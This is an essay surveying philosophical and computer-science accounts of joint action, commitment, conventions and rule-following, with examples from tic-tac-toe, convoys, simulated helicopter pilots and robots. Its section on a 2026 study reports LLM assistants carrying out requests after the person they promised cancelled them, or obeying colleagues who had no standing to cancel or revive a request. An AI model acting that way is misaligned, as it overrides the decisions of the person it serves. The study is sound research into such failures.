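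In another version, all three say they will come, but only in private conversations between two of them at a time. This creates three commitments between pairs but none among all three. Cignarale and Rincon Galeana represent each person's commitments by a point, a joint commitment of two people by a line, and one of three people by a filled triangle. The private conversations therefore produce an unfilled triangle. On Gilbert's account, the difference would matter if someone wanted to withdraw. Alex and Baldo could cancel their arrangement with each other without asking Carla, though each would still owe it to her to come.

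In this logic, a group is jointly committed to something if all its members belong to the current arrangement and the thing holds in every arrangement that leaves those members' points unchanged. So Alex and Baldo can be jointly committed to both coming even if neither is individually committed to this, since Alex's own commitment leaves open what Baldo does.

This is weaker than Gilbert's claim about Ned and Olive, though the two may look alike. In the logic, if the pair is committed to both coming, then Alex is at least committed to coming himself. Gilbert would agree, because she thinks a joint commitment binds each party individually. She also claims that people bound in this way might not intend to do their part, but the logic cannot express what anyone intends.

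### Traffic and a convoy

Computer scientists developed a version of the view that doesn't rely on what people owe each other. In *Teamwork*, Cohen and Levesque (1991) contrast ordinary traffic with a convoy, which is a team of drivers who have decided to travel together. Drivers in ordinary traffic move at the same time and coordinate by signs and the rules of the road, but they aren't a team, so traffic is a large-scale case of separate following.

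Cohen and Levesque had worked out the details with Nunes in *On Acting Together*, which they regarded as groundwork for artificial agents. Suppose driver A leads driver B until B knows the way home. Each intends to do his part as long as the other does, and both know this. That still isn't enough to keep the convoy together:

- If A realises that he doesn't know where B lives, he has to give up the goal of leading him there. Nothing in his intention prevents him from speeding away.
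- If B recognises the neighbourhood, he has what he wanted, and may pull over to enjoy the view without thinking about how A will interpret this.
- Even if neither of these things happens, each may suspect that it has. When A makes an odd turn, B may conclude that A is lost and make other plans. When B stops because of engine trouble, A may assume that B knows the way and drive on.
- B may be reluctant to stop for engine trouble at all, because he can't be sure how A will take it.

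One might try to solve the problem by treating the two drivers as a single agent who keeps a goal until he believes that it has been achieved or is impossible. But a single agent who discovers that his goal is impossible thereby knows to give it up. When one driver discovers this, the other may know nothing about it. Levesque, Cohen and Nunes therefore define a joint persistent goal, in which each member has to pass on such discoveries. For two agents x and y, a goal p and a background reason q for having it, the definition is:

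(JPG x y p q) = (MB x y ¬p) ∧ (MG x y p) ∧ (UNTIL [(MB x y p) ∨ (MB x y □¬p) ∨ (MB x y ¬q)] (WMG x y p))

MB stands for mutual belief, and □¬p means that p will never be true. In words, the two have a joint persistent goal if:

1. They mutually believe that they haven't achieved the goal yet.
2. They mutually believe that both of them want to achieve it.
3. Until they mutually believe that the goal is achieved, impossible or irrelevant, they mutually believe that each holds it as a weak goal.

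According to Tambe (1997), in *Towards Flexible Teamwork*, a member holds the goal as a weak goal if he either thinks that it is still to be achieved and wants to achieve it, or has privately found out that it is achieved, impossible or irrelevant and is committed to making this known to the rest. The goal becomes irrelevant when the reason for it no longer applies, for example if B was going home for a dinner that the host has called off.

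Under the third clause, B can't just pull over when he recognises his street, but has to signal first. If A gets lost, he has to tell B. Each can also infer from the other's silence that the plan hasn't failed, so B keeps following when A makes an odd turn. Mere suspicion that the other has given up isn't a reason to stop. The drivers sometimes carry on with a hopeless task for longer than necessary as a result, but each can count on the other to tell him eventually.

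The paper acknowledges that its definition has limits. The definition assumes that the members can always get a message through. It also rules out a joint commitment if one party suspects the other's goals, or even thinks that the other suspects him, because the required mutual belief is then missing.

The 1990 definition also differs from Gilbert's account when A speeds off without a word. Gilbert can say that A broke a commitment to B. On the definition, A and B never had a joint persistent goal, because the weak goals had to last until both knew how things stood. The definition describes the state of mind of committed teammates, and someone who behaves badly doesn't fit it. It also treats the hikers differently. Ned thinks that the summit is beyond him, so the joint persistent goal ends at once and leaves him with the goal of telling Olive. His plan to tell her halfway up is acceptable,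 since the definition sets no deadline, but what Olive tells Pam is false.

### Helicopters that abandoned each other

Milind Tambe, then at the University of Southern California, tested the idea on teams of simulated pilots. In a simulator built for military training, companies of up to eight attack helicopters flew to a holding point, sent scouts ahead, attacked and returned. At first the pilots followed coordination rules written for particular situations, such as a rule that a scout should report to those waiting behind after inspecting the battle position. This worked with two or three pilots. In demonstrations and exercises in 1995 and 1996, as the teams and missions grew, the pilots failed in ways nobody had anticipated.

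In one run, the commander broke off an engagement and flew home alone, leaving the company at the battle position. In another, a pilot destroyed an enemy vehicle without telling the others, who then planned an unnecessary detour around it. One pilot finished processing the orders early and left for the battle without the rest. When the only scout crashed into a hillside, the rest of the company waited indefinitely for a report.

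Tambe and his colleagues first added more special rules, but new failures kept appearing. Tambe then gave the pilots a general model of teamwork called STEAM, which is based on joint persistent goals. Before a team activity, a leader asks the members to commit to it, and the activity begins only when all have confirmed. This is close to Gilbert's open expression of readiness, and it stops an early pilot from leaving alone. At the end of an activity, the members must establish a mutual belief that it is over. The commander must therefore tell the company before going home, and the pilot who destroyed the vehicle must report that the detour is now irrelevant.

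The problem of the crashed scout needed a different remedy, since a dead pilot can't tell the others that the goal is impossible. In STEAM, each pilot also represents how the activity depends on its roles. Scouting requires both a scout and a company that waits, so if the scout is lost, the others can infer that the activity has failed and go home. If nobody had been assigned to scout, one of the remaining subteams can take over.

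Tambe reports that STEAM dealt with all nine failures on his list and almost all of those from earlier runs. His team reused all 283 of STEAM's teamwork rules for a second kind of helicopter mission, but only 38% of them for simulated soccer. The results support giving agents a general model of teamwork, but they don't show how much joint commitment contributed, because STEAM also monitored roles and replanned after failures.

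Simulated pilots who always kept each other informed also sent 10 to 20 times as many messages as pilots who weighed the burden of sending a message against the risk of confusion. When more than six pilots always communicated, the simulation of the attack mission no longer ran in real time. In the same mission, pilots who sent very few messages got stuck on the way to the battle.

### Who can let an AI agent off its promise?

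Tambe's pilots had explicit rules about when a commitment ends. An assistant based on a large language model usually has none, although it readily says "Will do" to people in a group chat. In *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?*, Wei, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested whether such assistants keep track of who can release them from a promise. A promise to one person is simpler than Gilbert's joint commitment because that person can cancel it alone, but it raises the same question of who has the standing to do so.

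In each episode of the experiment, a team member, say Alice, asks the assistant to do something once something else has happened, such as booking a room when the agenda is final. The assistant promises to do it. Later, either Alice herself or a colleague she has named to decide for her, another colleague, her manager or a bot cancels the request. Sometimes a colleague only reports that Alice has cancelled, or claims that the action is impossible. In one condition, Alice cancels and a colleague then says to go ahead. By default, only Alice and the colleague she named have standing to release the assistant from its promise, regardless of rank, but the operator's policy can give others standing.

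Wei and colleagues crossed 15 such conditions with two policies, two lengths of delay, eight kinds of task and three wordings, for a total of 1,440 episodes. One policy specified who may cancel a request and the other did not. They tested six models and reported results for the 1,080 episodes they hadn't used to tune their prompts. The assistants had the tools to do what they promised, unlike agents in other tests that promise things they can't deliver.

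The first four columns of figures below give the error rates, in percent, under the silent policy. The last column gives the share of fully correct responses without and with the explicit policy.

| Model | Drops a promise nobody cancelled | Acts although someone with standing cancelled | Drops without asking when someone without standing cancels | Acts when a colleague revives a cancelled request | Fully correct |
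|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 8 | 67 | 18 | 94 | 32 → 44 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 8 | 53 | 19 | 100 | 36 → 59 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 64 | 32 | 61 | 67 | 25 → 35 |
| gpt-6-luna | 36 | 21 | 58 | 72 | 29 → 49 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 31 | 4 | 64 | 72 | 35 → 63 |
| gpt-6.1-sol | 17 | 0 | 28 | 8 | 50 → 81 |

The two Qwen models make opposite mistakes. The smaller one acknowledges Alice's cancellation and then books the room anyway a few turns later. The larger one remembers cancellations but accepts them from almost anyone. When a colleague who had no standing to cancel the task told it directly to drop it, it did so in 89% of runs, and gpt-6.1-sol did so in 83%. gpt-6.1-sol's overall rate is much lower because it usually checked with Alice when a colleague only hinted or a bot posted a notice.

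Llama drops promises about as often when nobody has said anything as when someone without standing tries to cancel them, so it is probably forgetting the promises rather than deferring to colleagues.

Wei and colleagues then tried to find out what information the models lacked. Telling them that a promise belongs to the person they made it to reduced the larger models' deference, but hardly affected how often the smaller models acted on cancelled promises. Of the four models that clearly acted on cancelled promises, three did so more often when given a running note that the promise was owed to Alice. Gemma's rate rose from 53% to 74%, apparently because the note still listed the commitment as open after Alice had cancelled it. When the note also recorded the cancellation, the rate fell to 32%.

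In a final test, five of the models kept their own ledger of promises, and all except Llama then nearly stopped acting on cancelled promises. But without the explicit policy, the models also recorded cancellations by people who had no standing to cancel them, in 42% to 85% of the relevant runs. Combining the ledger with the policy raised gpt-6-luna's fully correct responses from 49% to 83%. The other four models improved by 4 to 10 points over the policy alone, which is too small to rule out chance. The workplace was synthetic and Alice's replies were scripted, so the rates may differ in a real office.

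## The view that roles, conventions and plans suffice

In *Cooperation*, Salomone-Sehr uses the example of a big firm to argue that people can cooperate without sharing an intention. A worker on such a firm's assembly line might follow her boss's instructions and pass each part on in the state the next worker needs, without caring about the firm's profits or knowing what the part is for. She still seems to be cooperating with her colleagues and her boss, simply because she fills a role that fits with theirs.

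### The employees who don't care

Salomone-Sehr distinguishes two ways people might share an intention. They share it distributively if each has an intention with nearly the same content, as in Bratman's account. They share it collectively if the group itself has the intention. He argues that the firm's employees may not share an intention in either way.

Each employee intends to do what her own job requires. A welder's intention is about welds and a bookkeeper's is about invoices, so the contents of their intentions don't overlap. Each can do her job well without intending that the firm make money.

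An activity can serve a purpose that the people engaged in it don't intend. Driving below the speed limit serves to prevent accidents, even when the driver only wants to avoid a ticket. Similarly, the firm's pursuit of profit doesn't show that its employees intend profit collectively, even if nobody on the shop floor pursues it individually. Salomone-Sehr grants that their work serves this end and that the end may explain how they work. For instance, they might work staggered shifts because this raises output.

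Gilbert's account of joint commitment doesn't fit the employees either. On her account, the parties create a joint commitment themselves and act in light of it, whereas these employees took over roles that somebody else designed and think only of their own duties. A defender of Gilbert might say that the employees jointly committed to letting management assign the roles. But that would require them to have expressed to one another their readiness to commit, and a new employee may simply sign a contract with the firm.

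Christian List and Philip Pettit hold that a group can have a mind of its own if it has a procedure for combining its members' attitudes. A hiring committee that votes on its criteria one by one may end up intending to hire John, even though no member intends to. To show that cooperation doesn't require a group mind either, Salomone-Sehr imagines an old-fashioned firm whose director makes every decision alone. The employees send him reports, but only his preferences determine what happens, so the intention is his, not the group's. Yet the employees seem to cooperate just as well.

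Ludwig could answer that an employee can think of her colleagues as "the people who work here" and intend that they all make the product by whatever plan the management has. Many employees probably do intend something like this, so the argument needs examples of employees who clearly don't.

### Two painters and a house

*Massively Shared Agency* (Shapiro 2011) describes a case in which Abel offers Baker and Charlie $1,000 each to follow his instructions. He tells Baker to scrape the old paint off his house and Charlie to put on a new coat. Halfway through, Charlie announces that he is quitting. Baker says it makes no difference to him, since he will get his money anyway.

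If Baker had intended that the two of them paint the house, he would have done something about this, such as picking up a brush, telling Abel or trying to talk Charlie out of leaving. His shrug shows that he intended only to follow Abel's instructions. Yet Shapiro says that if Charlie changes his mind and finishes the job, the two have intentionally painted the house together.

If Abel had promised to pay only for a finished house, Baker and Charlie would have had to intend that it get painted, however little they cared about it. But large organisations employ many people on Baker's terms. A programmer at Microsoft, for example, may get her salary whether or not the new operating system works.

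Larger groups create a further difficulty for Bratman. To intend something is to regard it as settled, and the philosopher David Velleman asked how one person can settle what two people will do. Bratman answered that I can settle it if I can predict that you will intend it too once I do. Shapiro points out that this answer works less well as groups grow. Suppose three people plan a party, and each is happy to go ahead with just one of the others. Nobody's participation is decisive, so nobody settles whether the party takes place. In a large company, most employees have never heard of each other, so their intentions can't depend on each other.

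Shapiro's positive idea comes from Bratman himself, who identifies shared intention by its role in coordinating actions and plans and in framing bargaining. Abel's plan, combined with each painter's separate willingness to obey him, coordinates the work equally well, and Abel can settle disputes by giving an order. Shapiro concludes that something other than a shared intention can do its job. On his account, a group intentionally does something together when:

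1. There is a shared plan for the group to do it.
2. Each member intentionally follows her part of the plan.
3. The members resolve conflicts about it peacefully and openly.
4. All of this is common knowledge.
5. The first two conditions bring the activity about.

A group shares a plan if its members accept the plan and someone designed it, at least in part, so that they could do something together by following it. In a large group, it is enough that most members accept it. Accepting a plan includes letting others do their parts, whatever those turn out to be. Shapiro contrasts a chorus line whose dancers take off their hats with men who take off their hats in church. The men act alike, but normally nobody has designed a plan for them to show respect collectively.

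The designer doesn't even have to intend that the group succeed. In another of Shapiro's examples, a parent asks the children to pick up their toys but doesn't have much hope that they will. Each child does it to please the parent and would prefer that a sibling refuse, so as to look good by comparison, but they still clean the room together.

The weak point is the claim that Baker and Charlie painted the house together intentionally. Ludwig can agree that they painted it together, since both were agents of the same painting, but deny that they did so together intentionally, because only Abel intended the whole. Salomone-Sehr is more careful on this point than Shapiro and says that his own argument leaves open whether *intentional* collective behaviour requires a shared intention. The examples of the firm and the painters are therefore stronger evidence against Ludwig's claim that all cooperation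 involves shared intention than against his account of doing something together intentionally.

### Intentions that belong to an institution

Bratman has accepted part of this criticism. In his 2022 book *Shared and Institutional Agency*, he no longer expects everyone in an institution to share its intentions. He starts from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's view that a social rule is a regularity in behaviour that people also treat as a standard, criticising themselves and others for falling short of it.

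Institutions have procedural rules for deciding what to do, such as a rule that the board votes on spending. Bratman says that an institution intends an action if its procedure favours that action. He had already argued in *Shared Intention, Organized Institutions* (2021) that such an intention doesn't require a corresponding shared intention. In his example, a medical supply company intends to send supplies to a certain country. Some of its staff want to reduce suffering, others to keep promises to donors or comply with the law, and the company needn't decide between these reasons.

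Bratman's theory still uses shared intention to explain what it is for people to treat a rule of procedure as a standard. As Roth (2023) explains in his review of the book, Bratman divides the people under a social rule into a kernel, who share a policy of following it, and a penumbra, who conform because it is convenient or because so many others do. The assembly-line worker would normally belong to the penumbra of her firm's rules, while the managers who uphold them would form the kernel.

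Roth asks why Bratman needs the kernel. If ordinary strategic reasons can explain why people in the penumbra follow a rule, and even why they criticise those who break it, a simpler theory might explain everyone's behaviour by such reasons. Bratman could answer that people in the penumbra are adapting to a rule that others already uphold. That answer is plausible for a company's voting procedure, but less so for rules that can persist once everyone expects them to be followed.

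Brown (2025), in *Bratman on institutional agency*, objects that an institution needs more than procedures to act for a reason. Suppose an oil company's procedure favours reducing activity in a river delta "to safeguard birdlife". The company may have adopted this wording only because green investors are watching. It may even check that the birds benefit, because its profits depend on it. The procedure's output and the company's care for the birds don't show why it acted, which we need to know to decide whether it deserves praise. But Brown argues for a more robust kind of agency at the level of the institution, so even if she is right, it doesn't follow that the employees must share an intention.

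### What cooperation requires instead

Salomone-Sehr's own account of cooperation in *Cooperation* has two conditions. People cooperate if their activities are coordinated and nobody undermines anyone else's agency.

Activities are coordinated, in his sense, if they interlock to serve a common purpose. Two boxers in a clinch adjust to each other's moves, but each is trying to frustrate the other, so the clinch isn't coordinated. Two people who clean the same beach without any regard for each other have the same purpose, but their activities don't interlock. The activities on the assembly line interlock because the supervisor has made each worker's task a step in one project.

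The second condition excludes coercion and exploitation. In Bratman's example, Japanese troops force British prisoners of war to build a bridge over the River Kwai. The troops and prisoners might share an intention to build it, but Salomone-Sehr denies that they cooperate. A shared intention is therefore not sufficient for cooperation either. The condition also implies that employees of an exploitative firm don't cooperate, even if production runs smoothly. Salomone-Sehr accepts that people who disagree about what exploitation is may disagree about who is cooperating.

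He thinks that people outside organisations can also cooperate without shared intentions. For example, Claude is climbing the wall at his gym when his friend Dominique, who wants to practise instructing, starts telling him which holds to grab. Claude would rather be left alone, but he follows her instructions to avoid upsetting her, knowing she will soon turn to her own workout. At one point she names holds she thinks are out of his reach, hoping he will notice some closer ones for next time, but he makes a special effort and reaches them. So they don't even agree about which holds he is to use.

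Perhaps Dominique and Claude both at least intend to do something together. Salomone-Sehr replies that if this intention is too vague to guide what either of them does, it explains nothing about their behaviour. If it is specific enough to guide them, their intentions differ again, since Dominique wants to teach and Claude wants to keep the peace. This is a good reply, but the example is less convincing than that of the firm, because one could also say that Claude is just putting up with Dominique.

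His account also covers commuters who adjust their paths to avoid colliding in a crowded station. Bratman uses a nearly identical case as an example of people who are not acting together. Salomone-Sehr says that the commuters are sharing a crowded space together, and that station staff might thank them for their cooperation. But officials also thank people for their cooperation when they have merely obeyed, so the phrase is weak evidence that the commuters are acting together.

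### A plan that explains why people conform

Salomone-Sehr (2023), in *How to be minimalist about shared agency*, widens the question from cooperation to acting together of any kind, including under coercion. He proposes that people act together if and only if their activities conform to a common plan, and the plan helps to explain why they jointly conform to it. He represents a plan as:

P = ⟨A, G, h⟩

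Here A is a set of actions, G is a set of purposes, and h specifies how the actions depend on one another. In Abel's plan, A contains the scraping and the painting, G contains a freshly painted house, and h requires Baker to scrape each wall before Charlie paints it.

Salomone-Sehr's main example is a company of narcissistic ballet dancers, each of whom would rather dance alone. They all follow the steps assigned by an authoritarian choreographer, and they perform the ballet together although only the choreographer intends the whole. In one version, the choreographer arranges the stage so that one dancer believes he is performing a solo. Salomone-Sehr is inclined to say that even this dancer is dancing with the others, but concedes that the case is marginal. Salomone-Sehr's account therefore does not require common knowledge, whereas Shapiro's does.

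The plan has to explain why people conform to it *jointly*. Suppose two people each happen to intend that they both jump at the same moment, and they do. Each person's plan explains why that person jumped, but nothing explains why both did. Salomone-Sehr says that they didn't act together, and thinks Ludwig's account implies that they did. If he is right, his account is stricter than Ludwig's about coincidences, even though it requires less of people's minds.

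When there is a planner, Salomone-Sehr also requires the plan to work in the way that it specifies. It isn't enough for the plan to help cause what people do. Suppose a mother plans to have her two children clean their rooms, and mentions it to their father before telling them. This gives him the idea of making the older child clean a room as a punishment, and the little sister copies her sibling. Both children do what the mother planned, and they do it because she made the plan, but they aren't carrying it out.

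A plan can also emerge without anyone designing it. Passengers leaving a packed subway car in New York bump into the person in front if they walk too fast, and the person behind steps on their heels if they walk too slowly. By trial and error, they settle on a common speed. Wanting to avoid a collision doesn't by itself explain why they keep to this speed, since many others would have worked too. They keep to it because anyone who now deviates is likely to bump into somebody. Salomone-Sehr concludes that they are following a common plan, and so are acting together.

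### Conventions and the dropped call

The philosopher David Lewis had already explained in *Convention* (1969) how a rule can sustain itself without anyone having agreed to it. In one of his examples, the telephone system in Oberlin, Ohio, cut off local calls after three minutes. If both people rang back, they got a busy signal, and if both waited, nothing happened. Giving each person 1 for a restored connection and 0 otherwise, the situation is this game, with the original caller's payoff first:

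| | Other person rings back | Other person waits |
|---|---|---|
| **Caller rings back** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| **Caller waits** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |

If both people toss a coin to decide whether to ring back, they get through half the time. They always get through if the caller rings back and the other waits, or the other way round. Lewis calls each of these two combinations a coordination equilibrium, because neither person would gain if either of them alone acted differently, and here both would be worse off.

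People in Oberlin came to expect the original caller to ring back when a call was cut off. Lewis counts this as a convention because nearly everyone conforms, expects others to conform, and prefers to conform as long as the others do. They would also have been willing to follow the opposite rule if that had been the custom, and all of this is common knowledge. Neither person has to intend that the two of them restore the connection together. The caller can reason that the other person will wait, so she should ring back.

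In *Cooperation*, Salomone-Sehr objects to treating Lewis's theory as an account of what coordination is. People sometimes coordinate even when each has an incentive not to, as when flatmates take turns cleaning although each would prefer to skip a turn. He thinks their actions are coordinated because they fit together for a purpose. Lewis's theory is more useful here for explaining how a rule can keep people coordinated, which leaves open whether they are acting together. Drivers who keep to the right follow a convention, yet Cohen and Levesque chose traffic as their example of people who are not a team.

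### Traffic rules for robots

In the 1990s, the computer scientists Yoav Shoham and Moshe Tennenholtz proposed coordinating artificial agents by "social laws". A designer decides in advance what each agent may do in which situation, instead of controlling the agents centrally or having them negotiate. The law must prevent conflicts while still allowing the agents to achieve their goals. Shoham and Tennenholtz showed that finding such a law is computationally hard in general but can be easy in particular cases.

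Suppose several robots move around a four-by-four grid, and the law requires each to move one square at every tick of a clock, in the direction of the arrow it is standing on:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | → | → | → | ↓ |
| **2** | ↑ | ↓ | ← | ← |
| **3** | ↑ | → | → | ↓ |
| **4** | ↑ | ← | ← | ← |

The arrows form a single loop through all sixteen squares. Only one arrow points into each square, so robots that start on different squares can never arrive at the same one at the same time, even if the grid is full. Every robot can reach any square within fifteen ticks without messages or information about where the other robots are. But a robot on B1 needs all fifteen ticks to reach A1, right next to it, and it can't stop anywhere because the robot behind would run into it.

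LLM agents can settle on a rule without a designer. *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (Ariel Flint Ashery, Luca Maria Aiello and Andrea Baronchelli, 2025) reports experiments with groups of 24 to 200 agents. In each round, two agents paired at random each picked a name from the same list. They received a reward if their names matched and a penalty if they didn't, and each then saw the other's choice. An agent remembered only its own recent rounds and didn't know that it belonged to a group. The groups nevertheless converged on a single name. They tended towards particular names even when individual agents had shown no preference at the start. A small minority that always used another name could sometimes make the whole group switch.

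This is closer to the subway passengers' trial and error than to a convention in Lewis's sense, since the agents can't have common knowledge about a group they haven't heard of. But Salomone-Sehr applies his account of acting together only to beings that act intentionally, so he sets honeybees aside. If the robots and the LLM agents don't act intentionally, his analysis at most suggests a way to describe their coordinated behaviour. Asarnow's *Shared Agency without Shared Intention* raises a related question about small children and some animals, which interact in sophisticated ways without the plan-like intentions that Bratman's theory relies on.

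### What excludes the strangers

The strangers at the blackboard conform to the Rules of Play, which one can treat as a plan with a part for each of them. But the rules don't explain why their marks fit together, so on Salomone-Sehr's account they aren't acting together. Lewis's theory excludes them because neither has expectations about the other, and Shapiro's does because neither has accepted a plan.

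None of these conditions refers to a shared intention, and a change to the example suggests that the rules can explain the marks without one. Suppose a caretaker leaves each stranger a note and a few coins. The first is to add an X in an empty square whenever he finds an even number of marks, and the second an O whenever she finds an odd number. Both are to stop once there is a line of three or the grid is full. Neither knows what the marks are for or wonders who makes the other marks. They might draw the same five marks as before, but now the caretaker's plan explains why the marks alternate. On Salomone-Sehr's account, they are filling in the grid together, although only the caretaker has an intention about the whole grid.

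But it would be odd to say they are playing tic-tac-toe. They resemble Carol, who turned over the cards in Flip without knowing there was a game. So Ludwig could be right that players of a game need a joint intention, even if people can do other things together without one.

The two people on the website are harder to classify, because both know that they are playing tic-tac-toe. The website's designer wrote the program to let pairs of visitors play and to assign them X and O. The designer's plan explains why their moves fit together, so Salomone-Sehr's account implies that they are acting together, as it does for the dancer who thinks he is alone. But they do not meet Shapiro's condition of common knowledge or Ludwig's requirement that each intend to act through the other's intention.

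Salomone-Sehr's condition excludes coincidences without requiring a shared intention, but many other cases satisfy it. He says that two colleagues who greet each other in an elevator act together if they follow the usual ritual because people disapprove of those who don't. Men who take off their hats in church may do so for the same reason, yet Shapiro denies that they act collectively. An account that excludes the men in church, or the commuters, must require more of the participants than being made to conform to a common rule. Shapiro requires them to accept a plan designed for them and to let the others do their parts. If we also require each of them to want the others to succeed, and to be ready to act if they don't, we exclude Baker and the assembly-line worker as well, and the resulting condition is close to requiring a shared intention.

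## When an agent breaks the rules by mistake

Mia and Leo are playing tic-tac-toe on a blackboard. Mia puts an X in square 5, Leo puts an O in square 1, and Mia puts an X in square 3. Then the phone rings. When they come back, both think it is Mia's turn, so she puts an X in square 7 and completes the diagonal. She has moved twice in a row, which the second Rule of Play forbids, but neither notices.

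Ludwig calls a departure from the rules through mistake or inattention an inadvertent deviation. Players may fail to notice it, as here, or notice it and ignore it. For example, Leo might count three Xs and one O while wiping the board and decide that it isn't worth mentioning. Mia and Leo set out to play but made marks that don't fit the rules, unlike the strangers at the blackboard, whose marks fitted the rules although nobody was playing.

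### Did they play a game?

Ludwig distinguishes two ways to understand a concept like tic-tac-toe. On the strict reading, play counts as tic-tac-toe only if it fits the rules. On the ballpark reading, play that comes close enough also counts.

Ludwig favours the strict reading. One reason to agree is that if someone pointed out the three Xs and the single O, Mia and Leo would probably say that the game didn't count, and perhaps play another. If coming close were enough, they would have no reason to discount it. The ballpark reading also makes it hard to tell similar games apart. If a king moves two squares once in an otherwise normal game of chess, the play comes close to chess, but just as close to chmess, where kings may do that.

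Ludwig also distinguishes playing tic-tac-toe from playing a game of it, so the strict reading doesn't have the implausible implication that Mia and Leo weren't playing at all. They were playing tic-tac-toe, even though what they produced wasn't a game of tic-tac-toe. Similarly, someone whose oven breaks down may have been baking a cake without having baked one.

The strict reading does not exclude every foul either. The rules of basketball include penalties for fouls, so a game with a foul and the resulting free throws still fits the game's full description. The four Rules of Play have no penalty for moving twice, so Mia's extra X falls outside the game they describe.

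Ludwig's strictness about games is consistent with his leniency about Sue and Jake, who painted a house together despite misunderstanding where Jake was to start. A house can be fully painted whichever end Jake starts from, but in a game the order of moves is part of what the players are trying to produce, so a mistake about the order can spoil the result.

The strict reading is harder to accept for long games. Suppose two amateurs play chess for four hours and never notice that one of them castled illegally. It is odd to say that they didn't play a game of chess. Ludwig could reply that we call it a game only loosely, but then many ordinary reports of amateur games are false without anyone knowing it. This matters little for joint action, because on both readings the players shared an intention to play by the rules. The readings differ only on whether the players fully succeeded.

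### What the other views say about the extra X

Reiland, a philosopher of language, attributes to Searle the view that people play a game only if they follow its rules or try to. Mia and Leo were trying to follow the rules, so on this view they were playing. Reiland thinks that even trying is unnecessary, since basketball players who foul on purpose are still playing. He requires only that the rules be in force for the players. If someone who fouls on purpose is still playing, so is someone who takes an extra turn by accident.

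This view still excludes the strangers, as long as the rules of tic-tac-toe weren't in force for them. But it leaves open what puts rules in force. Kathrin Glüer and Peter Pagin, quoted in Matthíasson's *Rules as constitutive practices defined by correlated equilibria* (2022), say that when we decide to start a game of soccer, we decide that its rules shall start to apply to us. If the players have to make that decision together, Reiland's condition may still require a shared intention at the start of the game, even if it doesn't require one for each move.

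On Bratman's account, the extra X seems to change little. Mia and Leo each still intend that they play, through both their intentions, and they still respond to each other. Their plans mesh even at the moment of the mistake, because they agree about whose turn it is.

Gilbert's account implies that their joint commitment also survives, since neither has tried to cancel it. It also gives Leo standing to tell Mia to rub out the X. If he notices the mistake and keeps quiet, he gives up a complaint he was entitled to make. On Cohen and Levesque's account, by contrast, a teammate who notices might have to speak up. If both players notice and carry on happily, they have arguably agreed to an exception.

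The mistake is more awkward for Salomone-Sehr, who requires people's activities to conform to a common plan. If the plan is the Rules of Play, Mia and Leo's activities no longer conform to it. He could say that they acted together only until the phone rang, or that approximate conformity is enough. The second answer is more natural, but he would have to say how closely their activities must conform. Lewis avoids this difficulty because his conventions require only that nearly everyone conform.

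Matthíasson explains why the extra X is a mistake without mentioning what Mia intends. He builds on work by Peter Vanderschraaf that treats a practice as a series of coordination problems, much like Lewis's dropped call. An action is correct if it lies on the equilibrium of the practice. Matthíasson applies this to rules themselves and regards chess as a further practice built from rules.

If this works, a group could have a standard of correctness without a shared intention to uphold it. But the standard can't come from what Mia and Leo expected at that moment, because their expectations were coordinated: both expected Mia to move and Leo to wait. The extra X is a mistake only relative to a wider practice of taking turns, which includes their own earlier games and other people's.

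### Plus and quus

Someone who sees only the marks might suspect that Mia made no mistake, because the marks fit a different rule that she may have been following. Under that rule, players take turns except after a phone call, when X moves again.

Saul Kripke raised a more general version of this problem in his 1982 book on Wittgenstein. Suppose a woman has only ever added numbers smaller than 57. She now works out 57 + 68 and gets 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" she has always meant another function, "quus", which works like this:

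x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57

x quus y = 5, otherwise

If the sceptic is right, she should have answered 5. She can't refute the sceptic by pointing to her past answers, because plus and quus give the same results for all the numbers she has used. No finite list of answers would be enough, since we can always define a function that first differs from addition at the next sum.

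If she answers 5, she may have made a bad mistake in adding, or she may have "quadded" correctly. Matthíasson calls the difficulty of telling these apart the problem of error. If we treat every wrong answer as a right answer to a different question, then no answer counts as a mistake.

Matthíasson stresses that Kripke's sceptic asks what makes it true that Mia was following one rule rather than the other, not how we know which one she was following. An observer who wants to know whether Mia slipped has a more modest problem, but still needs some difference between the two cases to look for.

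On a simple dispositional account, the rule someone follows depends on what she would do in other situations, so she means plus if she is disposed to answer with the sum. But people are also disposed to make mistakes, and on this account, their mistakes seem to be part of the rule. Yamada (2010), in *Rule Following*, replies that the relevant disposition needn't be a disposition to conform. In his example, a woman follows the rule to take a pill every six hours, but takes one every five because her watch runs fast. She acts when it seems to her that six hours have passed. Yamada doesn't think this is a complete account of following a rule, but it shows how a disposition can explain both why she usually conforms and why she fails in this way.

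### Would she take it back?

If the pill-taker learns that her watch is fast, she will presumably wait longer before the next pill, whereas someone who follows a five-hour rule has no reason to. So one might propose that a person follows a rule if she is disposed to correct a departure from it once she notices it. Mia passes this test if she would rub out the X after counting the marks. The strangers fail it because neither would care if the count were wrong.

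The proposal also seems to distinguish plus from quus. We can have the woman who answered 5 count out 57 beans and 68 beans, then count the whole heap. If she was adding, she will take back her answer when she gets 125, but if she was quadding, she will have no reason to.

But a quadder also corrects mistakes. If he absent-mindedly answers 125, he will take it back and say 5. So it isn't enough to say that a follower corrects her errors, because what counts as an error depends on the rule she is following. We have to specify which answers she would take back and which she would keep, without calling any of them errors.

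This is another dispositional account, though a more sophisticated one. It faces two standard objections, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* lists as finitude and systematic errors. The finitude objection is that a rule for adding covers infinitely many cases, while people can deal with only some of them. Yamada imagines a numeral in small print as long as the Great Wall of China. Nobody could read it, let alone notice and correct a mistake in adding it to another number. Yamada accepts that we can therefore follow the rule only for small enough numbers.

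Systematic errors are a more serious problem for the proposal. Suppose a child always forgets to carry the one. She adds 57 and 68, gets 115, checks her work in the same way and gets 115 again. She doesn't take back her answer, so the proposal seems to imply that she is following some other rule correctly, but most teachers would say that she is adding badly.

Even if she would take back 115 after counting beans or hearing the teacher explain carrying, that isn't enough to show that she is trying to add, because people also take back right answers when a confident classmate tells them to. To exclude the classmate and include the beans, we have to say which kinds of correction are relevant. The natural choice is those that lead to the sum, but this assumes that she is trying to add, which the proposal was supposed to explain.

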